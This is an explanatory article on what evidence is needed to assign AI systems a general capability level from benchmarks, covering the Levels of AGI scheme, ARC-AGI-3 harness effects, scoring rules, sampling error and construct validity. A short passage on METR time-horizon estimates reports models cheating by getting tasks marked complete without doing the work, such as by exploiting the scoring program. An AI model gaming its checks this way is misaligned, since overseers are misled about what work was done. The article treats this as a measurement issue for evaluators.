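# The evidence needed to assign a general capability level to an AI system from benchmark results

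## Capability levels, benchmark scores and the steps between them

In artificial intelligence (AI) research, a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI systems. A general capability level is a category for how well a system performs across a wide range of tasks, rather than one task or domain. "Expert" is such a level when people apply it to a system as a whole. Another is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which means roughly human breadth and quality of ability, though definitions differ. Developers and commentators often assign a level based on benchmark results, but researchers disagree about how much evidence this requires.

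If a language model correctly answers 340 of the 400 written questions in a school chemistry benchmark, it scores 85%, and anyone with its answers and the answer key can check that score by re-marking the answers. This can't verify the claim that the same model is a "Competent AGI". In a scheme that researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2023, that term means that a model does at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks. To check the claim, someone would have to decide which tasks count as cognitive, find adults skilled at each, test them and the model under comparable conditions, and settle what "most" means.

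### The "Levels of AGI" scheme

In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023, revised 2025), Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues examined nine existing definitions of AGI for what each lacked. They considered the Turing Test, in which a person tries to tell a machine from a human by conversing in text, insufficient because language models already pass some versions of it. They saw a possible yardstick in the OpenAI charter's definition, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", but objected that it left out abilities without a clear price and implied that a system must be in use before anyone can rate it. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig had argued that the language models of 2023 already were AGI because they could attempt so many kinds of task. Morris and colleagues replied that a model which writes code or does mathematics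 without being reliably correct has breadth but does not perform well enough.

From this review they drew six principles for any definition of AGI:

1. It should concern what a system can do and leave aside how the system does it. Human-like thought, consciousness and sentience are therefore not conditions.
2. It should take in both generality and performance.
3. It should require cognitive and metacognitive tasks, but not physical ones. Metacognitive tasks include learning a new skill and knowing when to ask for help.
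4. It should ask for potential and not for deployment, since law or ethics may keep a capable system out of use.
5. The tasks that test it should have ecological validity, which means that they resemble real tasks people value, even if such tasks are harder to score automatically.
6. It should describe a path with several levels instead of a single endpoint, much as the standard levels of driving automation do for cars.

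The scheme rests on the second principle. Morris and colleagues treat performance and generality as separate dimensions. Performance (depth) is how a system compares with people on a given task, and generality (breadth) is the range of tasks on which the system reaches a given standard. The two dimensions form a grid, with "narrow" and "general" as the columns. Level 0, below the five performance levels, is for things that involve no AI, such as a calculator.

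| Level | Performance required | Narrow systems placed there | General systems placed there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2. Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | none |
| 3. Expert | at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | none |
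| 4. Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | none |
| 5. Superhuman | better than all humans | AlphaFold, Stockfish | none |

Older accounts call the fourth level "Virtuoso", its name before the revision. A general system at the fifth level would be an artificial superintelligence.

From the second level upwards, the percentiles refer to adults who have the relevant skill, so a system's English writing is compared only with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. This restriction matters because a model that writes better French than 90% of the world's adults, most of whom don't know the language, might still write worse French than most fluent speakers.

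A system must also reach a level on most tasks to receive it as a general rating, so one outstanding result cannot raise the rating. AlphaFold predicts the three-dimensional structure of a protein from its amino acid sequence better than the world's top scientists, but it is rated as a narrow system because it does only that task. Morris and colleagues judged the language models of September 2023 Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most tasks, including mathematics and anything that depends on factual accuracy, so they rated the models "Emerging AGI" overall. They wanted developers to include this mix of levels in each model's documentation.

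Experts and developers disagree about whether any later system deserves a higher rating. OpenAI presented its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 as the beginning of an "AGI era", according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026). Shane Legg, who co-wrote the Levels paper, thinks the model falls short even of OpenAI's own definition of AGI, as the Chinese site 凤凰网科技 reported in *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026).

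### What the scheme leaves open

Morris and colleagues acknowledge that they give numbers for the performance dimension but not for the generality dimension. They leave open which tasks make up the general column, what share of them a system must master, and whether some tasks, such as learning a new skill, are required however many others it masters. They offer no benchmark because they consider building one too complex and think it needs people from many organisations and disciplines.

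"Levels of AGI" gives two indications of how many tasks a system must pass to count as general. Since nobody can list everything a general intelligence could do, the paper proposes a "living benchmark" with an agreed procedure for adding new tasks. A system that passes the majority of the benchmark at some performance level, including new tasks, would count for practical purposes as general at that level. But the paper also predicts that the required share will be "a very high percentage", though probably short of 100%, because individual people's abilities are uneven too. A system that passed 60% of the tasks would meet the first standard but not the second.

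The same gap affects attempts to show that a system has not reached a level. Morris and colleagues write that, in principle, it is enough to find tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot. But if a system can fail some tasks and still count as general, the number of failures needed to rule out a level depends on a percentage that nobody has set.

A percentile is only as reliable as the human sample it is based on. "Levels of AGI" rates the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert because it makes better images than most people can draw. That compares it with people in general, but the definition of Expert requires the 90th percentile of skilled adults. The paper describes its placements as approximate, and it did not base this one on a measured sample of illustrators. It also leaves open whether the people in the comparison may use tools, including AI tools. If they may, the human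 standard rises as the tools improve, and a system could drop a level without changing.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), an assessment of competing approaches to defining AGI, credits the scheme with making generality explicit but finds that the mapping from percentiles to levels needs further specification. It adds that there is no fixed procedure for changing the levels or choosing benchmarks, and that both remain tied to the institution that wrote the scheme. That institution also builds AI systems, so it may have a stake in how the levels are defined and measured.

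Another objection is that the scheme's two columns class every system as either narrow or general, with nothing in between. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, attributes this objection to Kasirzadeh and Gabriel. Their *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) instead proposes five grades of generality, based on how many tasks a system masters and how varied those tasks are. This would help classify a system that handles all office work and little else, but someone would have to draw more boundaries.

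*From AGI to ASI* (2026) deliberately keeps its categories coarse. It treats intelligence as a continuum, on which the exact threshold for AGI matters less than a clear difference between AGI and superintelligence. Coarse categories are reasonable for discussing how AGI might lead to superintelligence, but they give little help in deciding whether a particular system has reached a particular level, because the hard cases all lie near the thresholds.

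### Levels by kind of work, and thresholds for one domain

OpenAI uses a different kind of scale, with five levels. The company showed it to staff on 9 July 2024, and Bloomberg reported it two days later, according to PYMNTS. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) lists the levels as chatbots, which converse; reasoners, which solve problems at a human level; agents, which take actions; innovators, which aid in invention; and organizations, which do the work of an organisation. OpenAI placed itself at the first level and close to the second.

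These levels describe kinds of work and include no percentiles. Only the second has a human comparison of any precision. *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress* (Goldman, 2024) describes it as basic problem-solving on a par with a person who has a doctorate and no tools. Goldman also observed that the list does not mention AGI, so a reader cannot tell which level would amount to it. The order of the levels is also a problem. A system that could help a chemist invent a compound but could not run errands for a user over several days would meet the fourth description without meeting the third, and the published wording does not settle how to rate it.

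Domain thresholds differ from general capability levels, although their names can sound like general levels. OpenAI uses its Preparedness Framework to assess serious risks from its models in areas such as cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and AI self-improvement, and to determine what safeguards a model needs before release (Help Net Security, *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model meets the "Critical" threshold in cybersecurity if it can discover previously unknown security flaws and work out how to use them to attack many well-defended systems, without a human directing each step. The model may have suitable tools and access for this.

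Testers can look directly for the ability that a domain threshold describes. The standard is demanding but covers only one domain, so a Critical rating in cybersecurity doesn't show how well the model drafts a contract or learns an unfamiliar game. Domain thresholds also serve a different purpose from general levels. A developer may rightly act on a threshold while still unsure whether the model has reached it, because the consequences of missing a dangerous ability are serious. Such caution is a reason to add safeguards, but it is not evidence that the system has reached a general level.

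### Five steps from a score to a level

Suppose now that the developer of the chemistry model announces, on the strength of its 85%, that the model is an expert. Between the result and the announcement lie five claims, each of which assumes the ones before it:

1. An observed score: the model scored 85% on this test on this occasion.
2. A stable score: it would score about 85% again, and also on a reworded version.
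3. An ability: it scores 85% because it can do school chemistry.
4. A broad ability: it does comparably well across a wide range of other tasks.
5. A level: that breadth and quality meet the definition of "expert" in some stated scheme.

Doubt accumulates from one claim to the next. Someone who is 90% confident of each claim, given those before it, should be only about 59% confident of the last (0.9⁵). Each claim also needs its own evidence. Repeating the chemistry test a thousand times would provide strong evidence for the second claim but none for the fourth.

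Even the observed score can be wrong, because the answer key may contain errors or the marking program may reject a correct answer written in an unexpected format. The score also depends on the harness, the software around a model during a test, which sets its memory, tools and number of attempts. If a model scored 85% with a calculator and five tries at each question, a reader who does not know about those aids may wrongly compare that result with scores obtained under different conditions.

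A stable score requires robustness, meaning that performance stays about the same when the task is repeated or when features irrelevant to the ability change. Many language models choose their words partly at random, so they can answer the same question correctly on one attempt and incorrectly on the next. Changing the name of the student in the question or the order of the answer options should not affect the result, but sometimes it does. The precision of the score also depends on the number of questions. If the 400 questions are a random draw from a larger pool of similar ones, the usual 95% margin of error on a score of 85% is about 3.5 percentage points either way. If the 90th percentile of skilled adults were 87%, this test could not establish whether the model is above or below it.

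The central term for the third claim is the construct, which is the ability a test is meant to measure. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading the score as a measure of that ability. It can be poor even when the score is perfectly stable. For example, a model might pick out correct options from the way they are phrased, or its training data might have included the test tasks or close copies of them. The second problem is known as contamination, and it can cause a chemistry test to measure recall instead.

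The usual safeguard is to use held-out tasks, which testers have kept from the developer and which are absent from the training data. Google DeepMind's 2026 proposal for measuring cognitive abilities relies on held-out test sets for this reason, as the Japanese site @IT explained in *AGIはどうすれば実現するのか？* (2026). A held-out task can still be a poor measure of the ability. Morris and colleagues warn against using psychological tests made for people without first checking that they suit computing systems, because many may lack construct validity for such systems.

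Inferring a broad ability from a test result fails when a system does well on the tested task but badly on closely related ones. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, calls this "jagged intelligence". In Observer's *DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis Warns AGI Remains Years Away Despite A.I. Breakthroughs* (2026), he gives the example of models that can win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad but also make mistakes in elementary mathematics. Such mistakes would be surprising in a human medallist, which is why people so easily infer general competence from one strong result. Performance could vary even more across subjects than within mathematics, and the chemistry test contains no evidence on whether it does.

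The last claim can be false even if the other four are true. Assigning a level requires someone to choose a cut-off, the result at which a system moves from one level to the next. It also requires a comparison with people, because a score of 85% can't be converted to a percentile until skilled adults have taken the same test. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), the paper behind Google DeepMind's proposal, finds that existing efforts lack robust comparisons with people.

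It must also be clear whether the level describes a system at its best or in ordinary use. Morris and colleagues favour potential in their fourth principle, but they also want benchmarks that approximate deployed performance. They say DALL-E 2 may be an Expert system in theory but only Competent in practice, because most users cannot write the prompts that produce its best work. Both ratings can be correct, but a developer who announces only the higher one omits something most users would want to know.

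## How test conditions change a single score

*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by the ARC Prize Foundation on 3 September 2026, reports that the model scored 62.7% on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark with one harness and 99.9% with another. The foundation built the benchmark and ran both tests. OpenAI cited the higher score in its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. Both scores are accurate, but readers need to know how the foundation obtained them before comparing them with other scores.

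### What an ARC-AGI-3 game asks

Each task in ARC-AGI-3 is a small computer game with no instructions on what the controls do or how to win. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. A player might press a key, notice that a block has moved, find that it stops at a wall, and guess that the block has to reach a certain shape. The game waits for each move, so fast reactions don't help.

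*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduces a benchmark of games meant to test exploration, modelling how a game works, choosing a goal, and planning. Its designers left out letters, numbers and cultural conventions such as green for "go", so that outside knowledge gives little help. Each game starts with an easy tutorial level, and later levels combine what the player has learned.

The benchmark has 25 public games, 55 semi-private games for testing commercial models, and 55 fully private games for a competition. The foundation deliberately made the public games easier. With the official harness, OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public set and 7.8% on the semi-private set, so a score means little unless the report names the set. Both Astra results come from the semi-private set.

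### From actions to a percentage

ARC Prize scores a system on how few actions it needs compared with people who were also seeing the game for the first time. It calls this measure Relative Human Action Efficiency. For each level that the system completes:

level score = (human baseline actions ÷ AI actions)²

If the human baseline for a level is 10 actions, a system that completes it in 10 scores 100%, one that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. A level the system doesn't complete scores zero. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* weights each level by its number, so the fifth level counts five times as much as the first. A system that completes only the first four levels of a five-level game can therefore score at most 10/15, or 66.7%. The benchmark score is the average of all the game scores.

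A score of 62.7% therefore doesn't mean that the system solved 62.7% of the games. A system that finished every level but always took 26% more actions than the baseline would score about 63%. Another that matched the baseline on the first four levels of every five-level game but never finished the fifth, which is the hardest, would score 67%.

Small differences in the scoring formula can also change a score. The scoring documentation caps a level score at 115%, so that one lucky shortcut can't dominate a game. The formula in *ARC-AGI-3* caps the ratio of actions at 1.15 and then squares it, which allows 132%, although the paper's text also states a cap of 115%. A system that needs half the baseline actions on the first four levels of a five-level game and twice the baseline on the fifth would score 85% under the documentation and 96.5% under the paper's formula.

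Only moves in the game count as actions. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that the system is not penalized for time spent reasoning or for programs it runs on its own side. It could simulate a hundred moves privately and then play the best one.

The launch rules also stop a system that has used five times the human baseline on a level. ARC Prize calls the effect on scores negligible, because a system that slow would earn at most 4% of the credit for that level. But levels come in order, so a system stopped on the second level also cannot score on any later level.

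### Who the humans were

The human baseline comes from members of the public whom the ARC Prize Foundation tested in San Francisco. Its *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that 458 participants played in 90-minute sessions, earned about $130 plus $5 for each game they solved, and had one attempt at each game. *ARC-AGI-3* gives the number of participants as 486, across all 414 candidate games. About ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept only the games that at least two of them solved completely.

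For each level, ARC Prize sets the baseline at the median number of actions among the people who completed it. If an even number of people completed it, the baseline is the higher of the two middle counts. It excludes people who failed the level, so it describes a typical successful player, who may be better than a typical player.

ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games, by which it means that at least two people solved each one. Its table for the 25 public games lists 342 plays, of which 145, or 42%, ended in a complete solution. All ten people who played one game solved it, but only two of the fourteen who played another did. OpenAI used the published game logs to estimate that the average human tester would score 48%. A system that scores 50% may therefore already play about as well as an average tester, while one that scores 100% has matched a demanding standard that combines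 the results of successful players.

ARC Prize has changed this baseline once. Until April 2026, it used the second-best player on each level and capped level scores at 100%. It switched to the median because a single lucky run could set an unfairly tight standard, and it estimated that its changes raised scores by about half a percentage point. It also lists new versions of 15 of the 25 public games alongside the new scoring rule, so older scores on that set come from a slightly different test.

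### What each harness keeps

A language model has no memory between requests, so the harness determines what earlier material it receives at each turn. ARC Prize's Standard harness carries forward the notes that the model writes down. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests, in a form that outsiders can't read. It also uses compaction, which condenses older parts of a long conversation so that the model can still use them.

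OpenAI had argued for these features about five weeks earlier in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model could see its past moves and brief notes on them, but not the plans behind them. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and switched on compaction, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text.

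ARC Prize ran Astra with both harnesses at several levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model works through a problem before replying.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
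| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |

Raising reasoning effort from medium to maximum adds 24 points with the Standard harness. With the Provider Adapter, all four results are within 1.5 points of one another, and the best is not at maximum effort. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* noted that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even with reasoning effort set to none. Extra reasoning probably helps more with the Standard harness because the model has to rebuild its understanding of the game from its notes at each turn. Extra reasoning also lowers the bill, since a model that needs fewer actions makes fewer requests.

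A reader who knew only that the effort was "medium" could have met either 38.6% or 98.4%.

### Which harness is fair

When OpenAI published its July result, The Decoder reported, ARC Prize argued for a common harness because every model should face the same conditions. If each developer used its own software, a difference in scores might reflect the skill of the developer's engineers instead of the model's ability.

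*ARC-AGI-3* supports this with an experiment. The foundation hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tried the harnesses on the other games. On a variant of one game, Anthropic's model Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one built at Duke University. On another game, it scored 0% with and without the harness. The harness evidently contained a strategy that suited some games but not others.

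That is good evidence against a harness fitted to particular games, but weaker evidence against the Provider Adapter, because retained reasoning and compaction contain no advice about ARC-AGI-3 and any developer who pays for the model can switch them on. The paper predicted that the most general ideas from harness research would end up inside commercial models.

OpenAI says it trains its models to use their earlier reasoning and deploys them that way in ChatGPT and Codex. It argues that removing this reasoning in a test handicaps the model in a way those products don't. The human comparison also supports keeping the reasoning, because the people in San Francisco could remember what they had been thinking one move earlier.

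The adapter result is better evidence that Astra can learn and play these games efficiently, but the Standard result is better for comparing Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, because Sol's 7.8% on the same set came from the foundation's own harness. The fair comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%, which is still a very large gain. TNW found that many reports, including its own launch coverage, had compared 99.9% with 7.8% instead. ARC Prize decided to publish results from both harnesses from then on and said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI.

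A harness built for the benchmark can change a score even more. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues describe Schema, a harness that makes a model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happens in the game, and use it to plan. On the public games, the unchanged GPT-5.6 Sol model scored 13.3% with the official harness and 95.35% with Schema. The 99% in the title combines results from two Anthropic models. Opus 4.8 played first, Fable 5 replayed the games that scored below 80, and the researchers kept the higher score for each game. ARC Prize has not verified either the 95.35% or the 99% figure.

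Scoring a system on the better of two attempts raises its score without making it more capable. If a system solves a game half the time and its attempts are independent, it has a 75% chance of solving the game at least once in two attempts. Evaluators should therefore report how many attempts the system made and how they chose which ones to count.

### Scores that changed after publication

A published score can also change after the test is over. TNW reported that Fortune compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch post and found that the company had changed five metrics after publication. Astra's rate of hallucination (false statements presented as fact) went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2%. The score of Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, fell from 87.8% to 78% and then settled at 83%. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ExploitBench, a security benchmark, rose from 5.5%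 to 11.5%, and the higher figure came from a reasoning level that OpenAI doesn't sell.

OpenAI made these revisions; ARC Prize's table did not change. In a draft for journalists, OpenAI had listed its ARC-AGI-3 score as 98.6%, which matches the adapter result at maximum effort. OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluation scores vary by a few points depending on the model version, the software around the model and the run. Vincent Sunn Chen of the data company Snorkel AI agreed that scores often shift in the last hours before a launch, and proposed that companies say what changed whenever they revise a score.

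Top scores on ARC-AGI-3 have approached the maximum since September. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 100.00% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2, 99.09% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, all from November 2026. The rows don't specify the harness. GPT-6's 99.95% is consistent with the adapter result, while GPT-5.6's 7.78%, a few rows below, came from the older official setup. Someone who compares scores down the column will mistake part of the effect of the change in method for progress.

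### Cheating and faulty questions

Different marking rules can change a score even when the model and its answers stay the same. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In June 2026 it estimated the horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how it counted runs in which the model cheated.

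Cheating here means getting a task marked as complete without doing the work, for instance by exploiting the program that scores it. The estimate is lower if such runs count as failures than if they count as successes. The difference is so large because METR fits a curve of success rate against task length and uses the length at which it crosses 50% as the estimate. If the model still passes most of the longest tasks, that point lies beyond the longest task METR tested, and reclassifying a few runs can change it greatly. METR did not consider the figures robust.

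If a score is meant to show what work people can hand to the model, cheating has to count as failure because the work did not get done, though the model may still have been able to do it honestly. Leaving out the runs where the model cheated avoids scoring them as either success or failure, but if it cheats mostly on tasks it finds hard, the remaining tasks will be too easy.

The questions may also contain errors. In June 2026 the research group Epoch AI released a corrected version of FrontierMath that addressed errors in 42% of its problems. The hardest tier now has 43 problems, so a single faulty one moves a score by 2.3 points. Coding benchmarks have a similar weakness because they usually mark solutions with automatic tests, and a test that checks for a requirement missing from the task description will reject correct work. OpenAI's 2026 audit of SWE-bench Pro, a software engineering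 benchmark, also found faulty items.

If a benchmark's answer key rejects correct answers on 10% of the questions, a system that can solve 80% of the questions will score about 72%, and one that can solve all of them will score 90%. Repeating the test won't reveal the problem, because the key rejects the same correct answers each time. A score above 90% would be suspicious, since the system may have learned the key's wrong answers from contaminated training data.

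### Sampling error

Even a flawless test contains only some of the questions it could have asked. Suppose that a system has a probability *p* of solving any task drawn from a large pool. The result on one task is 1 or 0, with variance *p*(1 − *p*). The average over *n* independent tasks has that variance divided by *n*, and its square root is the standard error, the typical distance between the observed score and the score on the whole pool:

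standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

The standard error for a score of 80% on 100 tasks is √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 100) = 0.04, or 4 percentage points. The usual 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way, from roughly 72% to 88%. A tester needs four times as many tasks to halve the standard error.

The formula assumes that results on different tasks are independent, given the system's overall ability. Many benchmarks violate this assumption. If the 100 tasks are 20 passages with five questions each, a system that misreads a passage may miss all five. The variance then grows by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of questions per group and *r* is the correlation between results in the same group. With *m* = 5 and *r* = 0.5, the factor is 3, so the standard error rises from 4 points to 6.9 and the test is only as informative as about 33 independent questions. If the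 system always got all five questions in a group right or all five wrong, the test would be as informative as 20 independent questions.

In ARC-AGI-3, a player can't reach a level without finishing the one before, so the 55 games are a better unit than the levels for calculating the standard error. With a mean of 62.7% and game scores between 0 and 100%, the standard error can't exceed 6.5 points, which is much smaller than the 37-point gap between the two headline results. For the adapter scores of about 98.4%, the limit is 1.7 points, so the table isn't good evidence that high effort is better than medium.

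None of this is possible unless the developer publishes the number of tasks. According to TNW, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy of Stanford found that OpenAI's documentation for Astra omitted this number for the hallucination test. A rate of 4.2% has a standard error of 0.9 percentage points with 500 independent items and 0.3 with 5,000. The change between OpenAI's rates of 4.2% and 2% is hard to judge without knowing which item count is closer to the actual one.

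### What a score report must state

Before anyone reads a score as evidence of an ability, the report needs to give:

- the exact model and its reasoning effort, and whether customers can use that configuration;
- the benchmark's version and which set of tasks the tester used, with any known faulty items;
- the harness, with its settings for memory, tools and attempts;
- the scoring rule, including how it treats cheating, unfinished tasks and runs that the tester stopped;
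- the number of tasks, how they are grouped, and the standard error;
- every configuration that the tester tried, if the headline number is the best of several;
- who the human comparison group were, and whether it includes those who failed.

Astra scored 99.9% for action efficiency on the 55 semi-private ARC-AGI-3 games at high reasoning effort, with its private reasoning retained and older context compacted. This was the best result among the effort levels tested. With the Standard harness, its best score was 62.7%. The human baseline was the median first-time player among those who completed each level.

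## What one score can show about general ability

Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 is an accurate score with known test conditions, but it directly measures only how well the model plays 55 grid games. Inferring a general level from it also requires evidence that the games draw on general ability and that systems without such ability do badly at them. Psychologists faced this problem long before language models existed, because they also measure things nobody can observe directly, such as anxiety or intelligence.

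### Construct validity

An examiner can measure typing speed directly by counting words, but can't measure intelligence this way. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed an indirect way to check whether a test measures a construct such as intelligence. The researcher first sets out a theory of what should affect the construct, what it should affect, and which other constructs should go along with it. Cronbach and Meehl called these relations a nomological network. The researcher then derives predictions from the network and tests them. If a questionnaire measures anxiety, for example, scores should rise before an examination and fall after effective treatment. Each prediction that comes true supports interpreting the score as a measure of anxiety. If a prediction fails, the problem may be in the questionnaire, the theory or the experiment,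 and researchers need further studies to find out which.

The same method works for a benchmark that its designers call a planning test. Models that score well on it should also do better at other tasks that need planning. Their results should get worse as the required plans get longer, and barely change when the designers recolour the board. A high score alone doesn't test any of these predictions, so establishing construct validity requires other evidence.

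Samuel Messick, a psychologist at the Educational Testing Service, later argued that validity is a property of how people interpret and use a score, not of the test itself. A school chemistry test may be good for ranking pupils at the end of a course but unsuitable for deciding whether a language model is an expert. Messick described two main ways an interpretation can fail.

A test can cover too little of the ability it is meant to measure, a problem called construct under-representation. For example, some mathematics benchmarks reuse questions from an exam that forbids calculators, so the examiners chose numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A model could do well on those questions and still make mistakes with larger numbers.

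The other is construct-irrelevant variance, in which scores differ because of something other than the ability being measured. For example, a strict answer format can lower scores, and contamination can raise them.

Reducing one of these problems can make the other worse. ARC-AGI-3 leaves out language and cultural conventions, which removes a source of irrelevant variance but also excludes most of what people use their intelligence for, including everything they do with words.

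### A review of 445 benchmarks

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, examined how well the designers of language-model benchmarks deal with these problems. They started with 46,114 articles published from 2018 to 2024 in the proceedings of six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and screening by a language model left 522. Then 29 experts read those and kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. For each benchmark, a reviewer recorded the ability it was supposed to measure, its tasks and scoring, and the evidence its designers gave for their claims.

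| Practice | Share of the 445 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defines the ability it measures | 78.2% |
| Presents evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compares results with those of another benchmark for a similar ability | 35.2% |
| Compares results with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Draws at least some of its items at random from a defined set | 17.1% |
| Uses uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |
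| Uses complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

The 53.4% probably makes the field look better than it is, because the evidence reviewers counted included designers' own suggestions that their test came closer to what users want. Definitions were also less settled than the first row suggests, since nearly half (47.8%) concerned abilities whose meaning is disputed. At least 27% of the benchmarks relied partly on convenience sampling, meaning the designers took items that were easy to obtain.

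These percentages are approximate. When second reviewers independently assessed 46 of the articles, agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review covers only conference papers up to 2024, so it can't establish how good any later benchmark is. But it does show that readers can't assume somebody has checked what a benchmark measures.

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations. They ask designers to define the ability precisely, state which aspects of it the test leaves out, and measure its components separately. They also suggest testing unrelated demands separately to reduce their effect on scores. For example, if a benchmark requires answers in a strict format, a separate test can show whether the model can produce that format. They want designers to sample items from the whole range of possible tasks, and to explain what changes when they reuse an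 older dataset.

Even the first recommendation is hard to follow for general ability. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (Nguyen, 2026) lists learning, planning, knowledge, abstraction and efficiency among the facets of intelligence, and attributes several public disagreements to people weighing them differently. The researchers who called GPT-4 an early form of AGI in 2023 were impressed by the breadth and depth of its performance. Yann LeCun, who said that AI systems were not even as smart as a house cat, was referring to their planning and reasoning. They could all accept every published score and still disagree about a system's general capability level.

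### The objection to "general" benchmarks

Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues argued in 2021 that no benchmark can measure general ability. Their paper, *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, takes its title from a children's book in which the Sesame Street character Grover visits a museum that is supposed to contain everything in the whole wide world. They argued that a dataset can no more test general ability than a museum can contain everything.

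Raji and colleagues' main examples were ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, and GLUE, a set of nine English-language tasks such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. Researchers had treated progress on these as progress towards general visual or linguistic ability. Raji and colleagues objected that the designers had no systematic theory of which tasks make up that ability, so the selection was largely arbitrary. In the usual version of ImageNet, for example, around 120 of the 1,000 categories are dog breeds. They also argued that every dataset comes from a particular place, time and purpose, and that calling a benchmark "general" hides this. They wanted researchers to use benchmarks only for well-defined tasks and to study systems in other ways too, such as auditing them and analysing their errors.

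A finite test can support a general claim without containing every task. A pollster can estimate the views of millions of voters from a sample of a thousand because the pollster can define the electorate and draw people from it at random. Nobody has a list of all cognitive tasks to draw from, so a designer can make a test larger by adding tasks but can't tell how representative it is. This problem most affects claims that rest on coverage, and someone who defends a single benchmark can try to argue on other grounds.

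### A task that only general ability could solve

If only a system with general ability could pass a certain test, a pass would establish that ability, however few tasks the test contained. The Turing Test has some of this appeal because a conversation can turn to any subject, so a narrow system should eventually fail. ARC-AGI-3 has it too, because a player apparently has to work out each game as an intelligent newcomer would.

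Inferring general ability from one score assumes that no possible system, including those nobody has built yet, could get that score without general ability. People have been wrong about this before. In 1958 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, three pioneers of AI, wrote that a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual effort. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. It examined around 200 million positions a second and could do nothing but play chess. People use planning and judgement to play chess well, but Deep Blue won without general ability in either.

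Nguyen observes that the meaning of "intelligence" has shifted as systems succeeded at tasks that used to be hard. This is sometimes moving the goalposts, as critics of the sceptics say, but Deep Blue's victory did show that a narrow method could win at chess. Test designers can look for such methods in advance by paying people to beat the test with the least general system they can build. A test that withstands many serious attempts deserves more trust than one whose designers merely can't think of a shortcut.

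### Raven's matrices

Psychology seems to have a precedent for estimating general ability from a single test. Each item in Raven's Progressive Matrices, first published in 1938, shows a pattern of shapes with one piece missing, and the person picks the missing piece from six or eight options. The test has no words and covers almost nothing that people do at school or work, but psychologists use it to estimate general intelligence.

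A person's score on a matrices test, which uses shapes rather than words, can be evidence about their vocabulary because scores on the two kinds of test are correlated. When researchers give many different tests to the same large group of people, those who do well at matrices also tend to do well at vocabulary, arithmetic and memory. A general factor is a statistical dimension that accounts for this tendency of scores to rise together, and matrices scores correlate strongly with it.

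Even in people, one score on Raven's matrices gives only a rough estimate of general ability. Suppose that matrices scores and the general factor are both normally distributed and have a correlation of 0.7, a plausible value for adults. The general factor then accounts for 0.7², or 49%, of the variance in scores. For someone whose matrices score is at the 90th percentile, the best estimate of the general factor is around the 82nd percentile, with a 95% interval from about the 31st to the 99th. The chance that this person is at or above the 90th percentile in general ability is only about 30%, so if "expert" means the 90th percentile, this person probably does not qualify.

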